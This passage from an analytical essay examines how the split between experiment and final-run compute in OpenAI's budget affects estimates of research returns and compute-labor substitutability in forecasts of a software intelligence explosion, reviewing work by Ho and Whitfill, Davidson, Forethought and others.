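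The compute figure comes from OpenAI's total annual spending, so it includes serving and final training runs. The estimate of ε, however, started from the $1 billion research line and $700 million of salaries, which give compute a 59% share. A broader calculation that included stock awards, only research staff and more of the R&D budget gave about 75%, and the final value was 0.67. The formula therefore combines the growth of one compute total with the cost share of a different one.

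With these inputs, r is about 0.96. But r applies when both inputs grow, whereas in a software intelligence explosion labor would grow while compute stayed fixed. For a Cobb-Douglas function, Ho and Whitfill multiply r by labor's share, 1−ε, which cuts it to about a third. The table shows both figures for slower growth in experiment compute, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Yearly growth in experiment compute | r | r with compute fixed |
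|---|---|---|
| 3.7-fold, as for total spending | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 3-fold | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| 2-fold | 1.48 | 0.49 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.99 | 0.66 |

The unadjusted estimate of r is very sensitive to the split. It rises above 1 if experiment compute grew 3.4-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold. If the experiment share had fallen every year as fast as OpenAI's seems to have fallen between 2024 and 2025, r would be about 1.13. Spending also understates the growth in physical compute when chips become cheaper, and correcting for this would lower r.

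With compute fixed, the split no longer determines whether r is above or below 1. For r to reach 1, experiment compute would have to have grown only 1.13-fold a year or, at the original growth rates, compute's share of research costs would have to be below 16%. None of the budget figures for OpenAI are close to that share. The conclusion depends much more on the Cobb-Douglas form and the estimate of software progress than on the split.

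Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that at those values, with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years of full automation. These estimates don't include compute, so they don't require separating research compute from other uses. Reducing them by the same factor of three gives values between 0.4 and 0.6, so whether they imply acceleration or a slowdown depends on how much compute limits research.

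A count of papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from other fields, and OpenAI's staff count leaves out academics whose work the company draws on. Ho and Whitfill think including academia would raise r, because its researchers and chips have probably increased more slowly than those of AI labs. They also had only an average growth rate for software progress, so they had to assume steady growth.

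### Experiments with randomized compute budgets

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of existing data would reveal little more. They propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and measuring how much software innovation each group achieves. For this question, the main advantage of such a trial is that nobody would have to estimate the split, because the organizers would know how much compute each group received for experiments. Randomization would also keep the best researchers from systematically getting the most compute.

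They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The results would help in choosing between Whitfill and Wu's two models. A third set of experiments would measure how much software progress comes from better data. They think none of these experiments would settle the debate, because the models used to interpret the results may be wrong. Testing an idea at frontier scale also takes as much compute as a frontier training run, so few organizations could do it.

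*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes varying labor as well as compute, though doing so is expensive. Using AI agents in place of some human researchers would cost less. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling an input may not reveal much about σ, though. If labor and compute have equal weight, doubling labor raises output 1.33-fold when σ is 0.5, 1.41-fold when σ is 1, and 1.46-fold when σ is 2. A manager's guess isn't precise enough to distinguish reliably between these numbers, and a small trial might not be either. Ten times the labor would make the difference much larger, raising output 1.8-fold when σ is 0.5 and 4.3-fold when σ is 2. AI agents make such an increase more practical, provided their work is a fair substitute for human researchers' work.

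### Davidson's objections to extrapolation

Tom Davidson's April 2025 article for Forethought predates Whitfill and Wu's paper and responds to estimates from manufacturing and other industries. His warning about extrapolating from small changes in the ratio of labor to capital also applies to Whitfill and Wu's results. No lab has had a thousand times more labor for the same chips, although compute per employee changed far more at AI labs than capital per worker does in most manufacturing studies.

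Davidson adds that long-run estimates of σ tend to be higher than short-run ones. One explanation, which he takes from the economist Charles Jones, is that companies need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. A factory, for example, can't use a sudden influx of workers well until it reorganizes. Fast AI researchers might reorganize their work in days, in which case the long-run value would soon apply.

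He also objects to assuming that the weakest part of the research process limits the whole. Researchers could improve AI by extrapolating from small experiments, designing better ones, or building better software around existing models. Compute prevents an explosion only if it limits all of these routes, since a lab will use whichever works best.

Davidson bases his estimate of σ on a judgment about how much research could speed up. With equal weights on labor and compute, economists' estimates of σ imply that unlimited AI labor could speed up software progress by at most 2-fold to 100-fold, approximately. Davidson finds a limit below 10-fold implausible and one below 30-fold fairly implausible, so he thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute does little to slow progress early in an intelligence explosion, and the exact value of σ makes a large difference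 only after labor has grown about 100,000-fold.

This argument doesn't use a lab's budget, but it relies on an important assumption of equal weights, which give a ceiling of 32 at σ = 0.83. If compute's weight is instead its share of research costs, the ceiling depends on the split. OpenAI spent $4.5 billion on experiments in 2024. That was 72% of research costs if staff costs are counted as total pay ($1.75 billion), which lowers the ceiling to about 5, and 87% if only salaries are counted ($700 million), which lowers it to about 2. Davidson could reply that such low ceilings are a reason to doubt the budget-based weights, but someone who trusts those weights would reach a much more skeptical conclusion from the same σ.

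The split also affects his point that near-frontier experiments have become scarcer without slowing progress. If a lab spends 100 times as much on each model and its experiment budget also grows 100-fold, it can run just as many experiments at a thousandth of full size. These experiments become scarcer at a lab only if its ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute falls. OpenAI's ratio may have risen recently, so his argument is better supported for the early part of the past decade than for the last few years.

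Online critics gave another reason to doubt that compute and research labor are strong complements. They estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labor by three or four. Under strong complementarity, labor should by now be so scarce relative to compute that extra chips are nearly useless, and labs should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute. Davidson found this persuasive against the simple model that uses compute as the input, but less persuasive against one that uses the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed much less.

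### Models that fix σ in advance

Some forecasts don't estimate σ. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) holds experiment compute constant and sets σ to 1. In its scenario, AI replaces each human researcher with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times the labor. The median assumption is that this would initially make software progress 8 times faster, with a range of 2 to 32. The forecast gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one.

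An eightfold gain from 900 times the labor implies a labor exponent of about 0.31. Exponents based on OpenAI's 2024 budget give very different speeds. With $700 million of salaries and the $1 billion research line, the gain would be about 16-fold. With $4.5 billion of experiments instead of the research line, it would be 2.5-fold, or 6.7-fold if total pay replaces salaries. The choice of compute figure alone can therefore move the initial speed across much of Forethought's range.

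Forethought relied partly on researchers' answers to questions, which suggest that compute matters less than budgets imply. In one set of interviews, researchers expected to progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which corresponds to a compute exponent of 0.22 in a Cobb-Douglas function. With Ho and Whitfill's exponent of 0.67, the same cut would slow progress by 79%. Researchers may underestimate how much they depend on chips, or labs may be buying compute for reasons other than current research.

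Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the opposite simplification by treating experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, which rules out a software-only explosion from the start. They assume this mainly because they find it plausible and it simplifies the link between compute growth and AI capabilities. Because the model has no labor term to reduce the effect, an error in the growth of experiment compute would directly affect its estimate of research returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses σ for how easily one research task can replace another, so its assumption that σ is below 1 can't be compared with Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

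A later online essay treats the gap between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates as a reason to look beyond the constant-elasticity function. That function describes how inputs combine at one moment, whereas an explosion depends on how today's discoveries make tomorrow's research more productive. The essay proposes a model in which ideas increase the usefulness of both chips and researchers. In simplified notation:

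Ȧ = A^φ × (A^u K)^m × (A^v L)^n

The exponents u and v measure how much compute and labor benefit from better algorithms, while m and n measure how much each input contributes to new ideas. If the numbers of chips and researchers are fixed, growth becomes explosive when φ + um + vn is greater than 1. According to the essay, the most important unknown is probably v, the effect of better algorithms on AI researchers.

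The point about feedback is sound, but Whitfill and Wu had already placed their constant-elasticity function inside an equation for growth over time. They had left out the effect of better algorithms on research compute, as they accepted in the online discussion. The essay also assumes a σ of 1 without testing it, because its formula multiplies its inputs together, as a Cobb-Douglas function does.

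The gap between the two estimates is also not strong evidence against the constant-elasticity function. Even if the function were correct, a compute variable always set to one-third of training compute, combined with errors in final-run size, could produce a similar gap. If chips are held constant, the condition for an explosion can be stated without a compute split, but estimating m and φ from past data would still require knowing how fast experiment compute grew.
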